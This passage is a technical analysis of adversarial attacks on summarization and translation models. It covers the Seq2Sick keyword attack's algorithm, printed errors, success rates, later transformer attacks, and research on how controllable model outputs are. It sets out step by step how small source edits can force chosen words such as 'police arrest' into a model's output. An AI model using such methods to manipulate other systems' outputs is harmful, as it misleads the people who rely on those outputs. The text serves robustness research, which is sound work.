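The penalty adds up distances between embeddings rather than counting altered words, so replacing a word with a close neighbour adds less to the penalty than replacing it with a distant one. Cheng and colleagues hoped this would help preserve the meaning, though they acknowledge that words with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings.

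### A penalty that has little to do

The last device is a penalty on the distance between each altered embedding and the nearest word. Cheng and colleagues call it gradient regularization, which is a confusing name, since it penalizes a distance and not a gradient. They added it because the search often drifted into regions with few words or none, where even the nearest word was far away. If $D(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ stands for the sum of these distances over all the source words, and $R(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ for the group lasso, the attacker now minimizes

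$$L(\mathbf{X}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \lambda_1 R(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \lambda_2 D(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

The problem also requires every altered embedding to be that of a real word. For any text that meets this constraint, the distance to the nearest word is zero, and so is the whole third term. The penalty therefore can't favor one permitted text over another.

The penalty could still affect the route the search takes, but only when embeddings lie between words. If the attacker rounds every embedding to a word at each iteration before computing the gradient, the penalty is already at its minimum. It would matter more if the attack took several steps between roundings.

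### One iteration, step by step

Put together, the attack goes as follows:

1. Start from the original source text, with every $\delta_i$ equal to zero.
2. Run the model on the current text, compute the attack loss, and run the calculation backwards to get its gradient for each word's embedding.
3. Move each embedding a step against its gradient. The step size is $\eta$.
4. Shrink the changes. If the length of $\delta_i$ is no more than $\eta\lambda_1$, set it to zero. Otherwise shorten it by $\eta\lambda_1$ and keep its direction.
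5. Replace each altered embedding with the nearest one in the vocabulary.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of iterations.

Step 4 applies the group lasso penalty. The sum of lengths has no gradient at zero, so Cheng and colleagues handle it with a proximal operator, which for this penalty is the shrinking rule above.

As an example, we can give three words from a news sentence about Congolese rebels entering a town invented embeddings of two numbers each. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_1$ is 1, the threshold for shrinking is 0.5.

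| Source word | Change after step 3 | Length | Change after step 4 | Word after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rebels | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.5 | (1.2, 1.6) | detectives |
| town | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0.3, 0.4) | town |
| entered | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | (0, 0) | entered |

"Entered" has too little influence on the loss and goes straight back to where it was. "Town" survives the shrinking at half its length. Suppose the nearest alternative is "village", at (1, 1) from "town". The altered embedding is 0.92 away from "village" but only 0.5 away from "town", so it rounds back to "town". "Rebels" has moved much further. If "detectives" lies at (1.5, 1.5) from "rebels", the altered embedding is just 0.32 away from it, and the word changes. (The numbers are made up, but the replacement is real: it is one of the changes Cheng and colleagues' attack made to this sentence to get "police arrest" into the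 headline.)

The row for "town" also points to a weakness. A word changes only if a single iteration carries it more than halfway towards another word. Otherwise it rounds back. If no word gets that far, the next iteration starts from the same text, computes the same gradient and fails in the same way. The attack therefore depends heavily on the step size. In the AAAI version, Cheng and colleagues set both penalty weights to 1 for the keyword attacks but give no values for the step size, the margin or the number of iterations.

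### Errors in the printed algorithm

The six steps above don't match the pseudocode in the AAAI version, which seems to contain several mistakes.

The most serious problem is a plus sign in the pseudocode, which computes the new change as $\boldsymbol{\delta} + \eta \nabla L$. The 2018 version has the same sign. Adding the gradient raises the loss, but the objective is to minimize it, so following the pseudocode exactly would push the keywords further down the model's ranking.

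The AAAI pseudocode also sets each $\delta_i$ to zero before checking whether its length exceeds the threshold. The length would then never exceed it, so the shrinking rule would never apply, and every iteration would discard the changes made by the previous ones. The 2018 version sets $\delta_i$ to zero after the shrinking rule, where this makes sense as the alternative for changes below the threshold.

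The AAAI pseudocode shrinks the changes before taking the gradient step. The standard proximal method takes the gradient step first, so the shrinking that follows keeps words with little influence in place. If the shrinking comes first, it acts on changes left over from the previous rounding. The new gradient step then moves every word a little, including "entered" in the example, and only the rounding can bring them back.

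The update omits the distance penalty and uses only the gradient of the attack loss, even though Cheng and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the penalty's gradient is easy to compute.

These look like errors in the description of the method, and they don't cast much doubt on the results. An attack that increased the loss and restarted from the original text at every iteration would almost never place a random keyword in the output, yet the reported attack did so in more than 99% of the Gigaword summaries. The experiments must therefore have used something closer to the stated objective, which is a safer guide than the pseudocode for reproducing the attack.

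### Which devices make a difference

Cheng and colleagues tested all three devices by leaving them out, but they give the full results only in the 2018 version. In the AAAI version, they mention the experiments and give only one relevant result, the failure on 100 texts.

The evidence is strongest for projection, which means rounding to real words at every iteration. When rounding was done only once, at the end, the success rate was about 0%. The experiment doesn't rule out other ways of staying close to real words, such as rounding every few steps.

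Cheng and colleagues report that the attack changed about 5 words with the group lasso penalty and 16.5 without it. Their summarization inputs average between 30 and 36 words, so without the penalty the attack rewrote roughly half of a typical text. A different headline for a text changed that much is hardly a mistake. The attack therefore needs the group lasso to count as a small change to the source.

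Removing the distance penalty had little effect or mixed effects. This is expected because the penalty is zero whenever the embeddings match those of real words. Of the three devices, a simpler version of the attack could most easily omit this one.

### The cost compared with trying words one by one

Most earlier attacks on text used greedy search. Cheng and colleagues present Seq2Sick as an alternative because, they argue, the number of possibilities a greedy attacker has to search grows quickly with the length of the text.

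The Gigaword texts average 30 words. Assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker could replace one word in a text in about 30 × 50,000 = 1.5 million ways. Trying them all would take about 1.5 million runs of the model for the first replacement and about as many for the second.

Seq2Sick needs one forward and one backward pass per iteration. It still has to consider the same 1.5 million combinations of position and word, because the rounding step compares each altered embedding with the whole vocabulary. But each comparison only computes the distance between two lists of numbers, which takes far less work than running the model. Cheng and colleagues still say rounding is the slowest part of their method. To limit the work, they search only the model's own input vocabulary, whereas Gong and colleagues had searched a public set of embeddings for millions of words. Approximate nearest-neighbour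 search, which finds a close word without checking every one, would make the rounding faster still.

So the embedding search uses far less computation than exhaustive greedy search, but it is much less clear that it uses less than a greedy search with gradients. The HotFlip estimate works for words as well as characters, so after one backward pass the attacker can rank all 1.5 million replacements without running the model on any of them. Changing two words this way might need only two backward passes, plus a few forward passes to check the best candidates.

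*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) applies a similar approach to text classifiers. It also addresses the slowness of greedy methods when there are many possible attacks, but it keeps the greedy search and uses the size of the gradient to decide which parts of the text to change. In the example above, choosing which word to replace before searching for its replacement would cut the number of replacements to try from 1.5 million to 50,000.

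Seq2Sick may have an advantage over a gradient-guided greedy search because it can change several words at once. This could help if a keyword only appears when two source words change together and neither change does much alone. A later iteration can also reverse an earlier replacement, which a simple greedy search never does. It is hard to tell whether these advantages matter for keyword attacks, because the AAAI version compares success rates for Seq2Sick and HotFlip only on the easiest goal, changing the output in any way. Cheng and colleagues write that Seq2Sick easily reaches 100% on this goal, while HotFlip, changing one word, succeeded for 76.24% of summaries and 98.8% of translations. They don't say how many words Seq2Sick changed. The rest of their case against greedy search is based on the size of the search, not on measured running times.

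Like Seq2Sick, *TransFool*, a 2023 attack on translation models, combines several terms in one objective and projects the result back onto real words. It also uses a language model's embeddings to keep the altered source fluent and close in meaning to the original. For this, Seq2Sick's objective relies almost entirely on the distance between embeddings.

The Seq2Sick recipe in TextAttack, a toolkit that collects published attacks on language models, is a greedy black-box version of the original. It goes through the words in order of importance and swaps them for words with similar embeddings, without using gradients. Its goal is the non-overlapping attack, which has no keywords, so its success rates can't be compared with the keyword results of Cheng and colleagues.

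## How often the chosen keywords appeared

Cheng and colleagues ran the keyword attack on a summarization model and an English-to-German translation model, both word-level LSTMs with attention. They trained the first on 380,000 news sentences and headlines from Gigaword and the second on 453,000 sentence pairs. They attacked 1,000 sentences from Gigaword, 500 photo captions from Multi30k, and news texts from two summarization test sets, 624 from DUC2003 and 500 from DUC2004.

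The keywords were chosen at random, and the German ones were limited to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. An attack counted as successful only if all its keywords appeared in the output. In the table below, BLEU measures how similar the altered source text is to the original.

| Test set | Average length | Keywords | Success | Words changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 30.1 words | 1 | 99.8% | 2.04 | 0.801 |
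| | | 2 | 96.5% | 4.96 | 0.523 |
| | | 3 | 43.0% | 8.86 | 0.413 |
| DUC2003 | 35.5 words | 1 | 99.6% | 2.25 | 0.782 |
| | | 2 | 87.6% | 5.57 | 0.457 |
| | | 3 | 38.3% | 9.35 | 0.376 |
| DUC2004 | 35.6 words | 1 | 99.6% | 2.21 | 0.773 |
| | | 2 | 87.8% | 5.1 | 0.421 |
| | | 3 | 37.4% | 9.3 | 0.340 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 11.5 words | 1 | 100.0% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| | | 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| | | 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

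When the attack targeted one keyword, it almost always succeeded and changed only about two words per text. This is the main evidence for the view that the output is easy to steer.

The best single example, from the 2018 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, has three keywords. The input is a news sentence about a killer who attacks homeless people in their sleep, and the model's original headline was "homeless people get a taste of life". The attack replaced two commas with "dissidents" and "thai", and "stalking" with "modi". The headline became "thai police arrest # in crackdown on protesters", where # stands for a digit. "Dissidents" is close in meaning to "protesters", but the altered sentence does not mention police or an arrest.

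### What two or three keywords cost

Most attacks with three keywords needed far more than three changes. Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that changing fewer than three words is enough to get the desired output, but in the keyword attacks this is true only for a single keyword. Two keywords required changing about 15% of the words in a news text, and three required changing between 26% and 29%. The captions are much shorter, so even one keyword required changing 16% of the words. Three required changing 46%, which makes getting them into the translation less impressive.

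Success also fell steeply with the third keyword. If each keyword succeeded or failed independently, an attack that places one keyword in 99.8% of Gigaword headlines would place three in 99.4% of them. The actual rate was 43.0%, so the keywords must interfere with each other. The likely reason is that headlines are short. The original headlines that Cheng and colleagues print have five to nine words, so the model has to fit a headline around three keywords that take up at least a third of it. Translated captions are usually a little longer, which may explain why three keywords succeeded more often there. But the attack also rewrote a larger share of each caption, which could explain the difference just as well.

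It is also unclear how random the keywords were. The keyword examples in the AAAI version all use either "police arrest" or *Hund sitzt* (dog sits). Both pairs combine a subject with a verb that suits it, which a random draw would rarely produce. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they drew new keywords for every text. If they used the same few throughout, the success rates depend heavily on those words.

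The rates depend, too, on how much of the source the attacker is willing to change. In the 2018 version, Cheng and colleagues repeated the two-keyword attack without the group lasso, the penalty that keeps most words unchanged:

| Test set | Success with penalty | Success without | Words changed with penalty | Words changed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 96.5% | 91.4% | 4.96 | 16.53 |
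| DUC2003 | 87.6% | 95.7% | 5.57 | 15.74 |
| DUC2004 | 87.8% | 95.0% | 5.1 | 15.60 |
| Multi30k | 91.0% | 100.0% | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Gigaword is the exception, and it is odd that a less restricted search did worse there. For the captions, every attack succeeded once the attacker could change more than half of the words. The model could therefore produce all of those keyword pairs, and the 9% of attacks that had failed did so because the search found no way to get the keywords in without changing too many words.

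### Could the keywords have appeared by chance?

Cheng and colleagues report no control experiment for this, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*. They attacked an English-to-Chinese transformer on a test set of 1,418 news sentences, with one randomly drawn target word for each. When they replaced 30% of the source tokens at random, no target word appeared in any of three runs. They also tried TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for close substitutes, and used gradients to choose which words to swap. This succeeded 0.85% of the time.

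Seq2Sick succeeded 59.17% of the time, before Wu and colleagues discounted successes that were correct translations of the altered text. Randomly replacing a third of a sentence gives an attacker practically no chance of getting a particular word, so Seq2Sick's success comes from its search over embeddings.

### A revised attack on transformers

In 2023, Sadrizadeh and colleagues kept the outline of Seq2Sick but changed most of its parts. Their attack still moves the embeddings along a gradient and rounds them to real tokens. Its loss is the log-loss (also called cross-entropy) of the keyword at a single output position. Like Seq2Sick, it picks the position at every step where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest logit. The log-loss has no floor, but this hardly matters because there is only one keyword and the search stops as soon as that keyword appears in the translation.

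A second term penalizes changes in meaning. If $p_k(w)$ is the probability of keyword $w$ at the chosen position $k$, the attacker minimizes

$$-\log p_k(w) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}'_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}'_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$th source token before and after the attack. The cosine is 1 for identical tokens and lower for unrelated ones. Suppose the attacker replaces one token in a 27-token sentence with another, and the cosine between them is 0.4. The average distance is then 0.6/27, or about 0.022. With $\lambda$ = 10, the penalty is 0.22, so the replacement pays off if it makes the keyword at least 25% more probable. With $\lambda$ = 1, an increase of just over 2% is enough. Sadrizadeh and colleagues start at 10 and retry failed attacks at 4 and then at 1.

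Sadrizadeh and colleagues took the embeddings in this term from GPT-2, a language model. They trained GPT-2 further, together with a linear function that converts the translation model's embeddings into GPT-2's. The attack also uses GPT-2's embeddings to find the nearest token when it rounds. Seq2Sick uses the translation model's own embeddings for both purposes, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues argue that these may not reflect similarity in meaning, whereas a language model's do.

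They also write that the penalty ensures only a few tokens change, but this doesn't follow from the formula. For small movements, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so it has the same weakness as the squared length that Cheng and colleagues rejected. The rounding probably does more to keep most tokens unchanged.

The 2023 attack improves on Seq2Sick's rounding, which loses any step too short to reach a new word. The 2023 attack rounds to real tokens only if they form a sentence it has not tried before. Otherwise it continues from the unrounded embeddings, so small steps can add up until a token changes.

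Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested both attacks on Marian models, a set of publicly available translation transformers. They used 1,000 English news sentences for translation into French and 1,000 for German, averaging 26 or 27 words each. The target was either the word for "war" or an nth-most-likely word. Similarity is scored by a separate sentence-comparison model, where 1 means identical, and averaged over the successful attacks.

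| Target | Attack | French success | French similarity | German success | German similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 2023 attack | 99.29% | 0.83 | 83.84% | 0.77 |
| | Seq2Sick | 86.68% | 0.73 | 27.41% | 0.74 |
| 2nd most likely | 2023 attack | 76.13% | 0.91 | 78.60% | 0.90 |
| | Seq2Sick | 69.26% | 0.92 | 68.66% | 0.92 |
| 10th most likely | 2023 attack | 80.84% | 0.87 | 75.25% | 0.86 |
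| | Seq2Sick | 63.93% | 0.88 | 61.71% | 0.86 |
| 100th most likely | 2023 attack | 85.50% | 0.84 | 80.83% | 0.83 |
| | Seq2Sick | 61.87% | 0.83 | 62.58% | 0.81 |

These rates are high, and the translation models were much better than the LSTMs of 2018. An attacker with the weights could get *guerre* into almost any French translation in about eight seconds per sentence on one Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 38 seconds for Seq2Sick. Much of the translation also survived, with its BLEU score falling by 17% to 29%, depending on the target. Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report how many tokens they changed, so their attack can't be compared with the original Seq2Sick results on that measure.

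### Why Seq2Sick scored 100% in one study and 27% in another

Both rates are for putting one keyword into a German translation. The change from LSTMs to transformers can explain some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues report that the one-keyword attack had a 17% lower success rate on a transformer that reads pieces of words, which would put it at about 83%. Wu and colleagues' 59% rate was also for a transformer. But Seq2Sick forced *guerre* into French translations 87% of the time on a transformer of the same family as the German model.

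Seq2Sick succeeded with between 62% and 69% of the nth-most-likely targets on the German model, so the difficulty seems to come from the particular word, *krieg*, rather than the model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues print it in lowercase, although German nouns begin with a capital letter. If they also used lowercase in the experiment, the attack had to make the model write something that correct German rarely contains as a separate word. That would help explain why their own attack also did worse in German. This is a guess, and the lowercase may only be a mistake in the printed paper.

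The older attack's settings may also have affected its results. A step size that suits an LSTM's embeddings could be too small to change any word in a transformer. Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't say what settings they used for the older attack, or whether they let it retry failed attempts with a lower penalty, as their own attack did. Researchers generally have less reason to tune an older attack than the new one they are presenting.

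The 100% came from a weak model translating unfamiliar material. Cheng and colleagues trained it largely on parliamentary debates, news commentary and web pages, then attacked it on photo captions. Before any attack, it translated "A child is splashing in the water" as "Ein Kind im Wasser", which leaves out the splashing. An attack can presumably change a translation more easily when the model has low confidence in it.

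Neither number is typical, then. Apart from *krieg*, Seq2Sick's success rates with one keyword on transformers run from 59% to 87%.

### Why unlikely targets were harder in one study and easier in another

In the character study, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the success rate with the 100th-most-likely word was less than a tenth of the rate with the second-most-likely. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that success increases with n. The increase is clear only in French, where the rate rises from 76% to 81% and then 86%. In German it falls from 79% to 75% before rising to 81%, and with 1,000 sentences a difference of three points could be chance. Neither language shows anything close to the tenfold drop in the character study.

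The two studies set very different tasks under the same name:

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Sadrizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position used to rank targets | that of the word to be replaced | the one where the nth token is closest to the top |
| Where the target may appear | in place of that word | anywhere |
| Rest of the translation | must stay close to the original | may change |
| Limit on edits | 20% of characters, no new vocabulary words | a penalty, but no fixed limit |

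The choice of position probably matters most. Suppose a model is very sure of the fifth word of its translation and unsure of the twelfth. The second-ranked word might be 8 logits behind the first at the fifth position, while even the 100th-ranked word might be only 5 behind at the twelfth. An attacker who has to replace the fifth word would then face a larger gap at n = 2 than an attacker who can choose the position would face at n = 100. Sadrizadeh and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they fixed the position at the start and did not let the attack change it, even with second-most-likely words as targets.

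The limit on edits should also matter. The attack made larger changes to the source to reach more distant targets. As n rose from 2 to 100, the similarity between the altered and original sources fell from 0.91 to 0.84 in French and from 0.90 to 0.83 in German. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attacker could make larger changes only up to the 20% limit, and even within it, an attack did not count as a success if the rest of the translation changed too much.

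These differences can explain why the steep drop disappeared, but not why the success rate rose with n. Seq2Sick was also free to use any position, and its similarity scores fell just as far, yet its success rate went down as n grew, from 69% to 62% in French and to 63% in German. The two attacks gave opposite trends on the same models, with targets chosen by the same rule, so n alone doesn't measure difficulty. Retries may explain part of the contrast, because the 2023 attack tries again with a lower penalty when the first one keeps it from reaching a distant target, but that would only keep the success rate from falling.

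Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't explain the rise. One possibility is that a model's second choice is often a near-synonym of its first. In their own example, the model had translated "rescue package" as *plan de sauvetage*, and the target was *programme*. The attack changed "bureaucracy", several words further on, to the fragment "workforc", and the translation became *programme de sauvetage*. The attack had to make the model switch between two good translations of the same word, and there may be no obvious edit that does so. A word further down the ranking is more likely to have a distinct meaning, and the attacker can look for a source word that leads the model to produce it. The results for *guerre* fit this explanation. It can't have been the model's second choice in most of the sentences, yet the attack's success rate was 99% for *guerre* and 76% for the second choice. If the explanation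 is right, some of the extra successes at high n may be correct translations of a source text that now contains the target's meaning.

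## The case that these models are hard to control

Cheng and colleagues concluded that slight changes to the source can greatly change what a sequence-to-sequence model writes. Despite the high success rates of their keyword attack, they also judged these models "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers.

Their first two reasons come from the obstacles described earlier. The input is discrete, so a reader can spot even one or two replaced words. Forcing one particular sentence is also harder than changing an image's label, because the number of possible outputs is enormous. They add that these models can't generate some sentences at all.

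Cheng and colleagues' own measurements support the point about visible changes. They report the texts' perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts them. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing each word from 100 equally likely ones. The original DUC2003 news texts had a perplexity of 102, and the attack raised it to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two. Cheng and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the altered sentences keep their structure, but that is hard to reconcile with the two-keyword figure, which is more than three times the original.

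The rest of their case is reasoning. They didn't attack an image classifier themselves, and they didn't try to force a complete sentence.

### How many outputs a small edit can reach

A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what the sizes of the input and output spaces imply. Suppose the source has 30 words and the vocabulary has 50,000. An attacker who replaces $k$ words can then make $\binom{30}{k} \times 49{,}999^k$ different texts:

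| Words replaced | Possible source texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | about $2^{21}$ |
| 2 | about $2^{40}$ |
| 3 | about $2^{59}$ |
| 6 | about $2^{113}$ |
| 7 | about $2^{130}$ |

Without randomness in decoding, the model writes one output for each source text, so replacing two words can produce at most $2^{40}$ different headlines. There are $50{,}000^8$, or about $2^{125}$, strings of eight words. The attacker can therefore produce at most one in $2^{85}$ of them, and has practically no chance of forcing an arbitrary one. The attacker must replace seven words to have at least as many source texts as there are strings.

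Picking one keyword out of 50,000 words takes about 16 bits, far fewer than picking a whole sentence. Replacing one source word gives 30 texts per keyword, and replacing two gives about 22 million per keyword. Picking one of 1,000 image labels takes 10 bits, so in this respect forcing a keyword is much closer to attacking an image classifier than to forcing a whole sentence. Cheng and colleagues compare the usual goal of attacks on classifiers with the hardest goal of attacks on text models when they call text models more robust because whole sentences are hard to force.

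The count is too pessimistic in one way, because most strings of eight words aren't sentences. If each word has about 100 plausible choices, in line with the perplexity of the DUC2003 texts, there are only about $100^8$, or $2^{53}$, plausible strings. Three replacements would give enough source texts to cover them.

Counting the possible altered sources also overstates an attacker's control, because many of them lead to the same headline. Having enough source texts is necessary for control but doesn't guarantee it. Specifying three keywords takes about 47 bits, well within what three replacements offer, yet the attack on Gigaword replaced about nine words and still failed more than half the time.

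Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many input tokens it takes to control an output token. The attack targeted a small language model, which continues a text instead of translating it. Fort replaced tokens at the start of a random 40-token input, trying the whole vocabulary at each position in turn, to make the model continue with randomly chosen tokens. For a 50% success rate, the attack had to replace about 12 tokens to force one output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four.

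That averages about eight input tokens per output token, though by simple counting one could be enough. At that rate, forcing eight random tokens would take about 67 replacements, more than twice the length of a Gigaword text. A better search would presumably need fewer, since Fort's search went through the positions only once and never revised an earlier choice.

### Whether the obstacle is the input or the output

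Fort also attacked the same model by adding whatever numbers worked best to its embeddings, instead of choosing real tokens. Changing the embedding of a single token, which has 512 numbers, controlled about 24 output tokens. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing one embedding controlled more than 100. The decoder still had the same number of possible outputs, so the size of the output space can't be what protected it from the token attack. Fort concludes that splitting text into tokens is in some sense "a very powerful defense", because it leaves the attacker so few options.

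Embeddings have the advantage because each one holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each, while a choice of token carries only about 16 bits in total. But the token attack was more efficient, needing about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with about 22 for the embedding attack.

Chen and colleagues, a team that included four of Seq2Sick's five authors, had already made the argument about output space in their work on Show-and-Fool, the image captioning attack described earlier. They argued that if every caption counts as a label, the target is a tiny part of the space the attacker has to search. Show-and-Fool nevertheless forced the exact target caption almost every time.

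This is possible because an image has vastly more nearly identical variants than there are captions of any ordinary length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the attacker may raise each number by one step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, there are about $2^{238{,}000}$ possible images.

The number of keywords also made little difference with images. Show-and-Fool's success rate stayed between 96% and 97.5% with one, two or three keywords, while Seq2Sick's rate on Gigaword fell by more than half with the third. Even when Show-and-Fool failed to place all three, the caption usually contained one or two of them. Both attacks use essentially the same loss, with a floor and a mask against keyword collision. (Show-and-Fool's formula masks a position only if a different keyword already holds it, which supports the reading of Seq2Sick's mask given earlier.)

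The comparison isn't entirely fair to text models. Chen and colleagues took the keywords for each image from a caption that the model had written for another image, so the words belonged together and the model could combine them. Seq2Sick used random keywords, so some of its failures may come from combinations that don't fit into one headline.

*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) later extended exact control to partial captions. Together with Fort's results, the captioning attacks suggest that the protection comes mainly from the discrete input rather than from the decoder, so it may disappear when a system also accepts images or sound.

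### Whether some outputs are impossible

Cheng and colleagues give no example of a sentence that their models can't generate, but there is a known way for a single token to be impossible. The decoder's last layer computes the logit of token $i$ as $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the decoder's current state and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are fixed after training.

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, every $b_i$ is zero, and three tokens have the weights −1, 0.5 and 2. The third token has the highest logit when $x$ is positive, and the first does when $x$ is negative, so the second never does, whatever the source text. Real models have hundreds of numbers in the state but tens of thousands of tokens, so they can also have tokens that never get the highest logit.

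Tokens that a model can never rank first are rare in practice. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found such tokens in 13 of the translation models, all transformers, and in none of the 82 LSTM models. Nearly all the tokens were stray characters or other noise. Only two were recognizable word stems, one of them from the Russian for "preliminary", and the models could build those words from other tokens.

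The result applies only to greedy decoding, since beam search can keep a token that ranks second. It also covers only the last layer. Grivas and colleagues point out that a token can pass the test and still be very hard to produce, because the rest of the network rarely or never creates the state required to output it.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested three complete language models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, which is the set of outputs that some control input can produce. For passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, they searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. They succeeded for at least 97% of the tokens that actually came next in Wikipedia, and for at least 85% of the 75 tokens that were originally most likely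 to come next according to the model.

On Falcon-7b, the search reached only 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking. This is close to Fort's result of 50% with about 12 tokens, even though the models differ greatly in size. Among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many added tokens as likely ones. These percentages all concern a single output token, and they are lower bounds because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prefix exists.

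Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs can't be reached, but only for one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. The fixed text contributes a vector to the layer's output. Adding $k$ tokens can't cancel the component of that vector perpendicular to the target if the component is longer than $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the size of the added embeddings. The theorem is about vectors inside a model, so it doesn't identify any sentence that a complete model can't produce.

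Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove almost the reverse. A function is surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. In most modern transformers, a layer takes an input $\mathbf{x}$, normalizes it, applies some function $f$ and adds the original input back:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = f(\text{LN}(\mathbf{x})) + \mathbf{x}$$

The normalization, LN, has bounded output, so $f(\text{LN}(\mathbf{x}))$ is never longer than some length $M$. An input $\mathbf{x}$ produces the target $\mathbf{y}$ when $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{y} - f(\text{LN}(\mathbf{x}))$. The right-hand side is never longer than $\|\mathbf{y}\| + M$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map that does this leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the input the attacker needs. The same holds for a stack of such layers.

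Researchers looked for inputs that would make GPT-2 produce 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of random words, some 50 words long. They found inputs for all 45. But these inputs were embeddings that need not match any real token, with one embedding for every output position. The model also produced all the output tokens in parallel, without feeding each one back in to get the next.

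A translation model feeds its words back in as input, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the guarantee fails in that case. If the model instead feeds back its own output vector, the next vector can't be more than a fixed distance away. This limit also applies to vectors and doesn't rule out any particular sentence. They also stress that an input may exist but be impractical to find.

### An input that works and a small edit that works

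An attacker who can write the whole input often has an easy way to get an exact output. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) gives the example "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". Similarly, an attacker who wants a translation model to produce a particular German sentence can write that sentence in English and let the model translate it. This should work for most ordinary sentences, but it is normal use of the model, not an attack.

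Optimized gibberish prompts can also make a model produce an exact text. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), they succeeded for 91% of targets of up to ten tokens with the language model Vicuna and 71% with LLaMA 7B, but for less than 3% of random-token strings. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) describes the same tendency with optimized embeddings, which can produce longer passages of natural text than of random tokens. Both results support the correction to the count above, since plausible sentences are far easier targets than arbitrary strings.

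But these attacks needed long inputs. Lengthening the gibberish to 30 tokens raised the success rate against LLaMA on Wikipedia texts from 40% to 67%. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), an attack used 256 tokens to make a model write a specific 15-digit number, and the results suggest that the input must grow at least in proportion to the target.

None of these prompts had to resemble an existing text, but an attacker who wants to go unnoticed on a translation system has to start from someone's sentence and leave most of it alone. *GenCtrl* (2026) makes a related distinction between reaching an output from one starting point and controlling a model, which requires that every output in a given set be reachable from every starting point. It describes current models as "seldom controllable" even on simple tasks. A keyword success rate comes closer to measuring controllability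 because it covers many source texts, but each text is tested only with its own target. None of these studies forced an exact sentence by changing two or three words of a given source, and the count suggests that such an attack would usually fail.

### Why one word may be enough

All this matters less if the attacker doesn't need to control a whole sentence. In the example about the policeman, changing "helps" to "arrests" is enough, and the English mistranslation that preceded the 2017 arrest was two words long.

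Even an attack that visibly changes the source text can go unnoticed, because people usually rely on a translation when they can't read the source, as the police did in 2017. A strange word reveals the attack only if someone who knows the language checks the source.

However, the forced word still has to fit the sentence around it. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack had to leave the rest of the translation largely intact, and it failed at least half the time. Seq2Sick has no such requirement, and one of its successes turned "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages" into "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", which is obviously garbled.

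Another success is much more believable. The source reported that President Boris Yeltsin had stayed at home, nursing a respiratory infection, and the model's original headline was "yeltsin stays home after illness". The attack replaced "nursing a" with "cops cops", and the headline became "yeltsin stays home after police arrest".

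## The case that the success rates are overstated

The attack adds "cops", an ordinary word for the police, to the story about Boris Yeltsin's illness, so a headline that mentions police only repeats what the source text now contains. A keyword that appears for this reason counts towards the success rate, but it is an invalid success because the model hasn't made an error.

Wu and colleagues give a simpler example. An attacker wants an English-to-Chinese model to write *shuijiao* (to sleep), so the attack puts "sleeping" into the English sentence. The model then writes *shuijiao*, as a human translator would. The same thing can happen when the goal is to remove a word. In their second example, the attack replaces "working" with "slept", and the model correctly leaves *gongzuo* (to work) out of the translation.

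### The words behind "police arrest"

Cheng and colleagues print three summaries that the attack forced to contain "police arrest". In each case, the attack had written at least one word with a similar meaning into the source:

| Story | Words written in | Counterpart of "police" | Counterpart of "arrest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food shortages in North Korea | detectives, apprehended | detectives | apprehended |
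| Rebels in Congo | nordic, detectives, unknown-word marker | detectives | none |
| Yeltsin's illness | cops, cops | cops | none |

The first case is the weakest evidence that the attack works. The forced headline is garbled, but so is the altered source, which begins "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", so it's hard to see what a better headline would be.

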